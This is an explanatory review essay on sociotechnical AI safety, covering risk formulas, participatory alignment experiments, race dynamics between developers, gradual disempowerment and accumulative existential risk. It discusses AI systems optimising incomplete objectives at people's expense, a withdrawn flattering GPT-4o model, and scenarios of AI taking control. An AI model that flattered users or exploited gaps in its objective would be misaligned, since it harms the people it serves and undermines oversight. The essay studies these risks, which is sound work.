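Engineers' risk formulas rarely include findings about people. In *The Missing Variable*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) propose adding a variable called socio-technical alignment (STA) for safety-critical systems in which AI advises a human operator. "Alignment" here means that the machine, the operator and the organisation suit one another, not that a model follows its designers' intentions.

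The usual formula describes risk as a set of scenarios, *s*, each with a likelihood, *f*, and consequences, *c*:

*R* = {⟨*s*, *f*, *c*⟩}

Flehmig and colleagues put the new variable in front:

*R* = STA × {⟨*s*, *f*, *c*⟩}

STA is greater than 0 and no greater than 2. A value of 1 leaves the risk unchanged, a lower value reduces it and a higher value amplifies it. STA depends on three scores. The technical score reflects factors such as how clearly the system communicates its task and limits, the human score covers the operator's competence and trust in the system, and the organisational score covers safety culture and training.

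Flehmig and colleagues give the example of a station that refuels ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI system predicts whether escaping hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, which gives operators time to act before an automatic shutdown. Engineers then add a monitor for the AI and a check on its input data. Under the usual formula, these additions lower the risk because fewer leaks are missed. Flehmig and colleagues object that they also complicate the operators' job, and that a badly explained monitor could make matters worse.

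Flehmig and colleagues give no numbers, so the ones in this example are invented. The example also treats the multiplication sign literally, although they say only that it "indicates interaction". Suppose the chance of a serious accident is 1 in 1,000 a year and the damage would be £10 million. The expected loss is £10,000 a year. The monitor halves the chance of an accident, which reduces the expected loss to £5,000. But its warnings come without explanation, so assessors give the station a technical score of 1.5. The human and organisational scores are both good, at 0.6.

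| How assessors combine 1.5, 0.6 and 0.6 | STA | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Take the average | 0.9 | £4,500 |
| Take the worst score | 1.5 | £7,500 |

Flehmig and colleagues don't say how to combine the scores, but they do say that STA can fall below 1 only if all three dimensions are aligned. Taking the worst score satisfies this condition. Averaging could violate it here, because the two good scores would offset the poor one for the confusing monitor.

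The range is also lopsided, because a good fit could cut the risk a hundredfold but the worst possible fit can only double it. The Uber operator in Tempe who was looking at a phone probably raised the danger by much more than that. Analysts also risk double counting. If confused operators ignore warnings, accidents are more likely, and a careful analyst will already have raised *f*. Flehmig and colleagues accept that the ordinary formula can include such factors implicitly, but they worry that analysts will forget them.

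STA can't yet be measured. Flehmig and colleagues still have to develop and validate proxy measures for each score, don't know how to weight them, and say that their hydrogen case is not a formal validation. The variable is useful as a reminder to ask about training and safety culture before crediting a new safeguard. Using it as a number could lead people to treat a guess about an organisation as if it were as reliable as a measured failure rate. STA would be even harder to apply to a public chatbot, whose users have no training and don't belong to a single organisation.

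### Psychological harm in, systemic harm out

Fearnley and colleagues, most of whom work at the University of York, want a different change to safety engineering. Safety engineers have traditionally tried to prevent physical harm to people, property and the environment. Fearnley's team would add psychological harm but leave out systemic harm, by which they mean broad damage to communities, social structures or ecosystems.

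They define psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress. That includes passing frustration, but a system is unsafe only when the *risk* of harm is unacceptable, so a mildly annoying chatbot can still be safe. They cite social media law as precedent, where evidence of depression and disordered eating led legislators to treat psychological harm as a safety matter.

Fearnley and colleagues draw a "bow-tie" diagram to show that existing methods could cope. An analyst puts an unwanted event in the middle, such as a chatbot producing abusive text. Causes go on the left, including poor monitoring by the developer. Preventive measures, such as adversarial testing, go between the causes and the event. Consequences go on the right, with measures to limit the damage, such as a cap on how long people can interact with the chatbot.

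They stop there for two reasons. Systemic harms are slow and indirect and depend on politics and culture, so engineers have no workable way to identify or assess the risk. Including these harms would also broaden "safety" to cover "pretty much all values under the sun", a phrase they quote from the philosopher John Tasioulas.

The three-layer scheme exposes a difficulty with this boundary. The York team sort harms by kind, while Weidinger and colleagues sort evaluations by where researchers have to look, so a harm the York definition includes can be as hard to assess as those it excludes. Suppose that chatbots made ten million people very slightly lonelier. The York definition includes loneliness because it is a psychological harm, but the effect would be too small to show up in an ordinary experiment and would be mixed up with the effects of changes in work, housing and family life. Weidinger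 and colleagues give a real example in the link between social media and teenage eating disorders, which people suspected long before there was good evidence.

Some systemic harms, however, can be measured. The York team count racial bias in access to health care as a systemic harm. Obermeyer and colleagues measured such a bias in one widely used tool and helped to remove most of it in a test.

Even reliance is hard to represent in a bow-tie diagram, which centres on an event that happens at a definite moment, such as the appearance of abusive text. A person who gradually comes to prefer a chatbot to their friends may never pass through such a moment.

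Much of the York team's evidence also comes from the model rather than from its users. They cite a test in which AI tools promoted eating disorders in response to 23% of prompts, but the test did not show how those responses affected anyone. Another example is Dora, an automated assistant that holds telephone consultations with patients in Britain's National Health Service. If Dora takes all the easy cases, clinicians are left with only the hard ones and may burn out sooner. Researchers identified this as a possible risk but did not observe it. The example is still useful because the people at risk are clinicians rather than Dora's users, so a test of conversations with Dora would miss them.

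*What Is AI Safety?* rejects the York boundary. It holds that AI safety should cover every harm from AI, and should not be a branch of safety engineering, because a field's limits affect whose concerns institutions listen to. Fearnley and Habli, in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, see such widening as part of a trend in which "safety" has come to include milder harms and new kinds of harm. By that standard, the York proposal is a small case of concept creep, since it adds a new kind of harm and counts harms as mild as frustration.

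The York boundary is reasonable for engineers who certify products. An engineer working to a deadline cannot also certify a product's effect on democracy, and a certificate that claimed to cover it would be worthless. The boundary is much less convincing as a definition of AI safety for a government institute, which can commission surveys, wait for the results and employ people who are not engineers. The York team leave the remaining harms to "ethical AI", and somebody still has to fund that work and act on it.

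### Slow studies, fast models and no control group

OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o after only a few days. The trial by Fang and colleagues took four weeks, not counting recruitment and analysis, so a trial of that design could not have finished before the withdrawal. Even an ordinary model may be out of date by the time a careful study of it appears.

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by studying a feature instead of a product. Cheng and colleagues' findings about flattery should outlast the models tested, because later models can flatter people too. Weidinger and colleagues draw a similar distinction between behavioural experiments, which look for general effects, and user research, whose results often apply only to one product. But experiments that aim for general findings are less realistic, since a short conversation in an experiment is not much like a year of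 late-night conversations.

At the scale of a society, the harder problem is finding a comparison. If nearly every teenager in a country uses chatbots, the few who don't are unusual in other ways, and a comparison with teenagers of ten years ago would also reflect everything else that has changed since. Weidinger and colleagues suggest looking for cases where policy happened to give some places a technology before others. They also warn that evidence gathered after a release comes too late to prevent the first harm, and that by then a damaging technology may be hard to remove. This is a particular problem for gradual changes, such as a cumulative loss of human influence over decisions.

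Staged release would help with both problems. A company could give a new companion feature to randomly chosen towns and wait several months before offering it to the rest. The remaining towns would serve as a control group while the company could still decide against a wider release. Results from a few towns might not hold for a whole country, where friends and schools would be adapting to the feature at the same time. The company would also have to accept a delay and the possibility of learning that a popular feature was bad for people.

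## Participatory alignment: harm from values chosen by a few

Before anyone can study how a chatbot affects people, someone has to decide which effects matter, and that person usually works for the developer. Researchers in participatory alignment want affected people, or the public as a whole, to help decide.

1. What do they study? The values that developers build into a model, and how they choose them.
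2. Where does harm arise? In an objective or set of rules that a few people write and that leaves out what others care about.
3. What counts as evidence? Mathematical models, records of what people ask for when someone consults them, and comparisons of models trained on different principles.
4. What is the remedy? Public discussion and voting on a model's principles, repeated as its effects become known.
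5. Who must act? Developers, who would have to share control, and public bodies that could run or require the process.

### What happens to whatever an objective leaves out

The formal case for participation comes from a theorem about one person and one robot. The person cares about several features of the world, but gives the robot an objective that mentions only some of them because listing everything is impractical. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when the robot's efforts leave the person worse off. They assume four things:

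- The person always prefers more of every feature.
- The features compete for limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another.
- The objective covers only some of the features and never changes.
- The robot keeps raising its score until it gets as close to the maximum as the world allows.

If the world then settles into a final state, every feature omitted from the robot's objective ends up at its lowest possible level, because the robot could otherwise trade away a little more of it for something the objective rewards. This outcome is not necessarily bad, since the person might care very little about what was lost.

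Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two more conditions to show that the outcome is bad. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each extra unit of a good thing is harder to produce or matters less. Second, an omitted feature must be able to fall a long way. For any given level of harm, the person ends up at least that badly off if the feature's minimum is low enough. Choosing different features for the objective doesn't help if at least one is still missing.

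Suppose the designers of a video app care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement and the well-being of the community. Well-being is hard to measure, so they include only the first two in the objective. The three features come from a four-feature example by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, but the numbers here are invented. Reaching level *x* of any feature uses *x*² units of users' attention, and 99 units are available in total.

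| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Well-being | Objective (first two) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Early | 5 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| End, if well-being stops at 0 | 7.04 | 7.04 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| End, if well-being stops at −63 | 9 | 9 | −63 | 18 | −45 |

At first the app does some good, because revenue and quality are easy to raise from a low level. Later each gain takes away more well-being than it is worth. Lowering the community's score from 1 to 0 adds less than 0.1 to the objective. The bottom row shows what happens if indifference can turn into hostility and every point below zero frees one more unit of attention. The total has collapsed, but the objective, which is all the designers measure, has tripled.

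### From missing features to missing people

At the Stanford workshop on sociotechnical AI safety, as Valenzuela and Harding summarise, Hadfield-Menell reinterpreted the same mathematics by replacing one person who cares about three features with three people who care about one each. If the objective ignores the third person, the system leaves that person worse off by taking what they had and using it for the other two. Hadfield-Menell concluded that a founding worry of technical AI safety is also an argument for letting more people take part.

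This step is clever, but the theorem doesn't quite support it. Some workshop attendees pointed out that the features may not be independent. If community well-being rises whenever engagement quality does, the app can't raise its score without helping the person it ignores.

A more basic difficulty is that the theorem applies to every incomplete objective. Asking a thousand people produces a longer list than asking ten engineers, but the list will still be incomplete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also left combining several people's preferences to future work, and neither of their remedies involves consulting more people. One is to forbid the robot to change any feature missing from the objective, which they admit is hard when nobody has a list of those features. The other is to keep updating the objective so that it covers what currently matters most. This reliably helps if the robot doesn't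 waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can respond. A later theoretical paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), cites the theorem among works on limiting an AI system's power to optimise.

An omission can also be discovered without asking people. Obermeyer and colleagues found the one in the health-care software by checking medical records. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), which Hadfield-Menell wrote with Gillian Hadfield, suggests another way. Employment contracts never cover everything, and employees fill the gaps with their sense of what their community considers wrong. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to do the same.

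Constant updating does give participation a role, however, because somebody has to notice when an omitted feature is falling, and the people who depend on that feature are often the first to know. The theorem is therefore a better argument for letting affected people correct a system repeatedly than for surveying the public once.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, tried public participation on a language model. They used Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles, but had the public supply the principles. The model is long out of date, but the experiment is still instructive because *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes every step and most of the researchers' doubts about it.

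A survey company recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but the company's tools did not allow matching by race. Huang and colleagues screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements. The researchers supplied 21 examples to start with, and participants had to vote on up to 30 statements before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that training could not satisfy, such as for the AI to report crimes.

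Software then sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns, and scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If 95% and 40% agree, the score is only 0.38. It would still be 0.38 if the first group were twice as large as the second, although about three quarters of all participants would then agree.

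Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off score at 0.723. They chose 95 to match the number in Anthropic's existing constitution, because they wanted training to work as usual. They then merged statements that repeated each other and rewrote them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

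The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each version and kept everything else the same.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | 72.3% | 72.4% |
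| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as judged by raters | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, as judged by raters | 0 | 22 |

The raters' scores use the Elo scale from chess, on which a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. That difference was only just statistically significant, and one table in the paper labels the same score "harmfulness", which would reverse its meaning. In a test of social stereotypes, the public model was less biased in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability, though Valenzuela and Harding describe the differences in bias as relatively small.

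In the test of political opinions, neither model favoured one side more than the other model did, but the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less like those of Americans in every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model, which the public had asked to be impartial, more often declined to give an opinion.

### Does the model follow its principles?

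The experiment showed that a different constitution produces a somewhat different model. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether either model followed its constitution. Their best evidence on this point is a set of example conversations. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. This fits the public's wish for objectivity, but the researchers had chosen prompts that were likely to bring out such differences. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle.

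Some principles are also too vague for anyone to check whether an AI follows them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) cites "The AI should be fun" as an example from the public's statements. Even "be helpful" is unclear when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, since the model could help the student pass or help the student learn. Huang and colleagues did not ask participants how to resolve conflicts between principles, so the model had to resolve them. Vague wording probably also inflates the consensus figures, because people who agree that an AI should be unbiased may disagree about actual cases.

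These weaknesses are a reason to ask people about specific cases as well as general principles, as Huang and colleagues recommend, and to test the finished model against the answers. They are hardly a reason to leave the public out, since Anthropic's own constitution has them too. Participation can improve the choice of values, but technical alignment is still needed to make the model follow them.

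### Whose safety standards?

The public's influence also did not extend to the training data. Huang and colleagues trained both models on the same collection of harmful prompts, and later thought it might have been better to fit the prompts to the public's principles. Reusing data in this way seems to be widespread.

*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviews research in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of work on language technology. Dönmez and Falenska searched 37,260 abstracts from 2022 to 2025 for words such as "alignment", "moral" and "preferences", which left 1,089. Software removed irrelevant topics, then three people read the remaining 790 titles and abstracts and kept 281 papers about the social side of aligning text models. The review sorts these papers by what their researchers took alignment to mean.

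| What alignment means | Papers |
|---|---|
| Learning and optimising people's preferences | 75 |
| Compatibility with values, morals or cultural norms | 66 |
| Measuring and reducing bias | 45 |
| Obeying safety constraints | 32 |
| Fitting an individual user | 25 |
| Working across languages | 21 |
| Being factual and consistent | 17 |

When the readers labelled the target behaviour in each abstract, they most often chose "underspecified". Dönmez and Falenska found that researchers working on safety constraints often take their standards from existing datasets without systematically checking whether these are valid or whom they represent. For example, a team may reuse a list of questions that a model should refuse, and so adopt the judgement of whoever compiled it, perhaps in another country and for another purpose.

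Dönmez and Falenska closely read every paper on values, morals and culture but only a selection of those on safety, so "often" here is not a count. They also covered only one research community and only abstracts in English. The finding is still worrying, because an inherited standard can spread through many models without anyone deciding that it should. A developer could consult the public about principles and still leave such a standard in place.

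### Majorities, minorities and more than one model

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the 2023 experiment as a step towards more democratic alignment, but warns that it involves "a kind of rule by the majority". The people with most at stake may be few, and the scoring method gives them only some protection. A statement needs support in both groups, but the groups consist of people who vote alike on many subjects, so those who object to one statement may be a minority in both. If 5% of each group strongly object to a statement because it would affect them badly, and everyone else agrees with it, the statement scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and goes into the constitution.

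Majorities sometimes care about a minority's needs. The participants in 2023 paid more attention to disabled people's needs than Anthropic's constitution did, but a minority shouldn't have to rely on that concern.

One reply is to consult the minority directly. Researchers at Google DeepMind did so in a project called STELA, which Valenzuela and Harding describe. They held discussion groups with women, African Americans, Latino Americans and Southeast Asian Americans, and distilled the discussions into rules for a model. Experts such as human rights specialists then review the rules. The rules differed in important ways from those written by developers, and participants said they felt empowered by taking part. Somebody has to decide who is most affected before consulting them, and the workshop audience wondered who had chosen these four groups and whether a "white working class" group belonged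 among them.

Another reply is to stop looking for a single set of values. A developer could train several models on different constitutions, or let communities adapt one model. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (*Positive Alignment*, 2026) favour many legitimate centres of oversight over one, and want users and communities to decide what a good life involves. They worry that a model built to promote well-being could otherwise become paternalistic, nudging people towards its makers' ideals in the name of helping them.

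This kind of pluralism works well for matters that affect only the people who choose, such as how blunt a model should be or whether it discusses religion. It works less well when a model's behaviour affects outsiders, because a community could choose a model that demeans its neighbours. Dönmez and Falenska suggest a universal minimum that rules out serious harm, deception and coercion, with local norms layered above it and personal settings on top. This seems sensible, but somebody still has to write the minimum for everyone, so the original question returns on a smaller scale.

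### Consultation without power

The participants in 2023 could influence how a model behaved, but they could not decide whether Anthropic built it, sold it to particular customers or used their constitution in a product. They also could not refuse the system, an option that matters a great deal to researchers in fairness and justice. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) therefore distinguishes alignment from collective control, which also depends on who takes part at each stage, which decisions are open to them and how their input changes the outcome.

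The danger is that a company gains democratic credit without giving anything up. Huang and colleagues were aware of this, so they avoided claiming to represent the will of the American public and warned that their method could distract from public input into how AI companies are run. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) accepts that the experiment showed public input can work, but argues that only public institutions can give a model's principles democratic legitimacy.

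Later events partly support the critics. OpenAI funded similar experiments under the name Democratic Inputs to AI. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, it has since surveyed more than a thousand people about how its models should behave, and changed some of its published rules while rejecting other proposals. Anthropic issued a new constitution in January 2026. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that covers these projects, concludes that developers do not seem to have meaningfully adopted democratic governance of alignment.

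Defenders can say that limited influence is better than none, and that an open process helps outsiders hold a company accountable. Huang and colleagues released their data and code, so anyone can check which popular statements they left out. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* adds that the public can read and debate a written constitution much more easily than the private choices of paid raters. These are real advantages, but a fair test of participants' power is whether they can make a developer do something it would rather not do. A company that keeps the right to reject their proposals hasn't given them that power.

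Governments might do better. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that citizens continually develop the constitution for "sovereign" models, meaning models that a country controls itself. This would fit the theorem's lesson, because people could correct the principles as problems appeared. But it is a proposal, and its supporters say they want to start a discussion.

### Aligning institutions as well as models

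Edelman and colleagues think harm comes from the institutions around a model as well as from the choice of its values. Suppose someone joins a social network to find meaningful connection. The recommender system records this as engagement, the company reports it as daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. Aligning the recommender perfectly with the company's wishes would only make it better at keeping people scrolling. They therefore propose "full-stack alignment", which means simultaneously aligning AI systems and the institutions around them with what people value.

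They blame the failure on three things. Incentives at one level distort values at another. Shared goals are hard to express, so a debate about schools, for example, becomes one about test scores. And democratic correction takes years, which is too slow for technology that changes in months.

Edelman and colleagues' remedy starts with better records of what people value. A ranking of preferences can't distinguish a considered choice from an addiction, and a slogan such as "Family Values" may express political loyalty more than a personal value. They want "thick models of value", which also represent why something matters to a person and how it relates to their other values.

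The most developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation, devised by Klingefjord and colleagues. A chatbot interviewed participants about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some participants began with something like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible", but on reflection they cared about whether the girl could talk to mentors she trusted and connect the choice to her own faith. Participants then judged which values were wiser to follow in a given situation, and an algorithm combined these judgements. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% considered the process and its result fair, even if their own value did not win.

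That is encouraging for such a divisive subject, but it is evidence that people accepted the procedure, and the method does not include making a model act on the winning values. The designers also decided what counted as a value, which gives them a good deal of influence over people who really meant the slogan.

For institutions, Edelman and colleagues suggest intermediaries that bargain on behalf of thousands of users and pay an AI company according to how much those users' lives improve by the users' own standards. The company would then no longer earn more by keeping them online. In *Pluralism in AI Governance*, Wa Nkongolo (2026) similarly argues that national regulators should examine the institution that runs a model as well as the model.

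Edelman and colleagues admit that thick models of value are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. The payment scheme also needs a measure of flourishing that companies can't manipulate, which they list as an open problem. This is hard because any fixed measure of a good life will leave something out, and by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument a company paid to maximise that measure would have reason to sacrifice whatever it omits. The intermediary would have to keep revising the measure with its users. It would also have to persuade a company that makes good money from engagement to sign the contract.

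## Structural risk: harm from competition and gradual change

A company that tied its income to its users' well-being could lose business to a rival that kept people scrolling. Researchers who study structural risk look for harm in pressures like this, which can push competent, well-meaning people into dangerous choices.

1. What do they study? Competition between developers and between states, and the ways in which institutions depend on people.
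2. Where does harm arise? In incentives that punish caution, and in gradual changes that leave people with less influence.
3. What counts as evidence? Historical comparisons, mathematical models of competition, and long-run economic and political trends.
4. What is the remedy? Rules that change everyone's incentives together, and measures that preserve people's influence over institutions.
5. Who must act? Governments, often several at once, because a developer that slows down alone may only lose its place.

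### What accidents and misuse leave out

Analysts used to sort most AI risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm. The obvious response is to train one engineer better or punish one criminal, even if the next person in the same position would do the same.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railways before the First World War. Because timetables interlocked, a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. In a crisis, this put even governments that only wanted to defend themselves under pressure to mobilise. Historians still disagree about how far the railways contributed to the war, but a technology could clearly do great damage this way while working as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such situations to an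 avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the avalanche.

AI could have a similar effect on nuclear strategy. Nuclear states deter attack by making sure enough of their weapons would survive to strike back. If AI helped one state find another's missiles and submarines, the second state might fear losing them and escalate first in a crisis. The war that followed might not involve any AI weapons.

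Competition can also make AI more dangerous. When an Uber self-driving car killed a woman crossing the road in Tempe, its software had not identified her, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. More capable engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

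### Three meanings of "structural risk"

People have since used the term for different things. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with Jess Whittlestone, separates three of them:

- a perspective, which means examining the incentives behind any risk, including accidents and misuse;
- AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash;
- risks that AI makes more likely although the immediate cause need not involve AI, such as a nuclear war that begins because a state fears for its missiles.

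If "structural risk" refers to a perspective, it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, because any risk can be examined from that perspective. The question makes more sense if the term means harm without a malfunction or a malicious user. That narrower definition includes the nuclear example but excludes the Uber crash, in which the software also failed.

The AI researcher David Krueger objected in a comment that "accident" was too kind a word for the crash. He argued that the engineers must have realised that switching off the brake would probably make the car less safe, but put appearances first. The post's author largely agreed, replying that harm often comes from a mixture of malice, incompetence and incentives. Lawyers would call it reckless to knowingly risk causing harm. Incentives can explain the engineers' decision without excusing it.

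### A race between two developers

A small game with invented numbers shows how such pressure works. Two developers have equally good models and compete for a market worth £100 million. Each can release its model now or test it for three more months. If they release at the same time, they get £50 million each. If one releases three months earlier, it gets £80 million and the other gets £20 million.

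Each untested release has a 10% chance of causing an accident that costs each of the two developers £200 million, because customers turn against the whole industry. Each developer therefore has an expected loss of £20 million from every untested release.

| Expected profit in £ million (A, B) | B tests | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| A releases early | 60, 0 | 10, 10 |

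If B tests, A does better by releasing early (£60 million instead of £50 million). If B releases early, A still does better by releasing early (£10 million instead of nothing). The same is true of B, so both release early and make £10 million each, although each would have made £50 million if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Replacing A's chief executive with a more cautious one would cost A its £10 million and still leave B's untested model on the market.

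Liability can change the outcome. Suppose a court would order a developer that causes an accident to pay the public £150 million, which adds an expected cost of £15 million to each untested release. If the other developer tests, releasing early now brings £45 million, less than the £50 million from testing. If the other developer releases early, doing the same loses £5 million, while testing brings zero. Both therefore test. Any damages above £100 million would have this effect, as long as the court can trace the accident to the developer and the company can pay, which no company could do for the worst catastrophes.

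Verification instead makes an agreement safer to keep. Suppose both developers promise to test, and inspectors inside each company report any preparations for an early release. The honest developer can then release at the same time, so the cheat gets £10 million instead of £60 million. If inspectors catch cheating with probability *q*, a cheat can expect £(60 − 50*q*) million. This is less than the £50 million from testing whenever *q* is above 20%, so even fairly imperfect inspectors would be enough here. But inspectors can't create the agreement, and if each developer expects the other to release early, both still will.

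A large lead also removes the pressure to hurry. If A is six months ahead, it can test for three months and still release first, even if B skips its tests. Testing costs A none of its £80 million and avoids the expected accident. If A were only two months ahead, B could overtake it by skipping tests, so A would again have a reason to hurry.

These outcomes depend on how dangerous the developers think an early release is. If an accident cost each of them £400 million, being the only one to release early would bring just £40 million, and both would test without any agreement. A race may therefore continue because developers are too optimistic, and better evidence of danger could slow it. The game also leaves out harm to the public, which could make an early release bad for society even when it is good for both companies.

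### Krueger's "ditch of danger"

In his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger argues that better alignment can make this problem worse before it makes it better. Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it doesn't do what they want. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful before it becomes trustworthy, and developers then have a huge incentive to deploy it. Krueger calls this stage the "ditch of danger".

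Suppose a model fails at one task in 100, so a company trusts it with only ten important tasks and can expect 0.1 failures. A better model fails at one task in 1,000, so the company gives it 1,000 tasks and can expect one failure. The expected number of failures has risen tenfold even though the new model is ten times as reliable.

Krueger also argues that nobody invests enough in preventing human extinction, because everyone shares the benefit. He imagines a system that earns its developer a billion dollars and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With about eight billion people alive, that amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and the developer would bear almost none of that loss. If such systems existed, he says, we would probably all die very quickly. This seems too strong for his numbers, because an even chance of extinction would take about 700,000 independent deployments.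 His conclusion requires a higher risk per system or an enormous number of systems, and he does expect people to plug AI into nearly everything.

People can sometimes use a partly trustworthy system safely, as airlines do with weather forecasts, but Krueger argues that human supervision of AI will become very expensive. An organisation may take weeks to discuss a result and decide how to act, while an AI system could continue within milliseconds. He also dislikes the term "alignment tax", which is similar to Dung and Mai's "safety tax", because it suggests that a developer who pays the tax gets a safe system. He thinks humanity may have to forgo AI to a significant extent for a long time.

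The argument implies that improving a system's alignment does not automatically make it safer, because people will respond by using it more. This does not make alignment research a mistake, since a system has to pass through the risky stage of partial alignment to become trustworthy.

### Gradual disempowerment, link by link

Krueger also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which describes how AI could disempower people even if no single system ever turned against them. The paper starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to function. AI may weaken that need.

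| What institutions need | How the need protects people | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Workers earn money, and companies compete for what they spend | Companies buy machine labour, so less money reaches households |
| Taxes | Governments gain from educated, productive citizens and have reason to give them a say | Revenue comes mainly from the profits of AI |
| Soldiers, police and officials | They can question or refuse orders | Automated forces and offices carry the orders out |
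| Consent | Government relies on most people complying willingly, and fears unrest | Surveillance helps the state predict and stop protest |

The chain starts with labour. Wages and other payments for work have made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved on to others. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could compete with people at almost every kind of thinking, which would leave them no other work to move to. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would become less competitive than those that did not. Young people would also have less reason to train for jobs they expected AI to take, which would speed up the change.

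The argument linking taxes to representation relies on a comparison with "rentier states", which fund themselves from sources such as oil and have less need to listen to their citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Defenders of the argument can reply that Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so Norway does not show what would happen if a state needed neither its citizens' work nor their taxes.

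Culture could change in a similar way. A custom or ideology that badly harms its followers has usually died out along with the communities that held it. If AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology may be able to survive without healthy human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that one institution can't be relied on to correct another. A government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income, for example, but this would solve the economic problem by making citizens dependent on the state while the state came to depend less on them. Companies that had grown rich from automation could also use their money to influence politics, as tobacco companies did.

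People as a whole could lose influence even if no AI system sought power and each did what its operator asked. In the milder outcome, people are comfortable but no longer make the important decisions. In the worst, they can't afford land, energy or food in an economy no longer geared to their needs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. Much of the remedy it proposes comes after deployment, through how society adapts to AI and meets people's economic needs.

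Kulveit and colleagues propose watching for the change with measures such as labour's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Rising wages could mislead, because in their simplified model wages rise at first and collapse only as automation nears completion. They also suggest mandatory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and faster democratic procedures. A country that restricted AI while others did not could fall behind, so they regard such limits mostly as stopgaps, and they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

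### Collapse from many smaller harms

In gradual disempowerment, institutions may keep running smoothly without serving people. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a future in which institutions break down instead. It contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system suddenly taking control, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a collapse it can't recover from.

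Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake evidence has made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals have turned household devices into networks that attack power grids, and mass surveillance has destroyed trust. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem can make the others harder to solve. After an attack on the grid, for example, a government will struggle to tell people what to do if few of them believe it.

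If Kasirzadeh is right, some of the harms that AI ethics researchers study could also contribute to the catastrophes that AI safety researchers fear. But the scenario is a thought experiment showing how harms could combine, and it doesn't establish how likely that is. She leaves finding the critical thresholds to other work. Small harms can also make a society stronger if people learn from them.

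### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that both accounts leave out resistance. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh treat technology as the driver of history and describe a society that moves towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He objects that their feedback loops only make matters worse, whereas in real history people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight over it. He cites the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door, which people can decide not to walk through.

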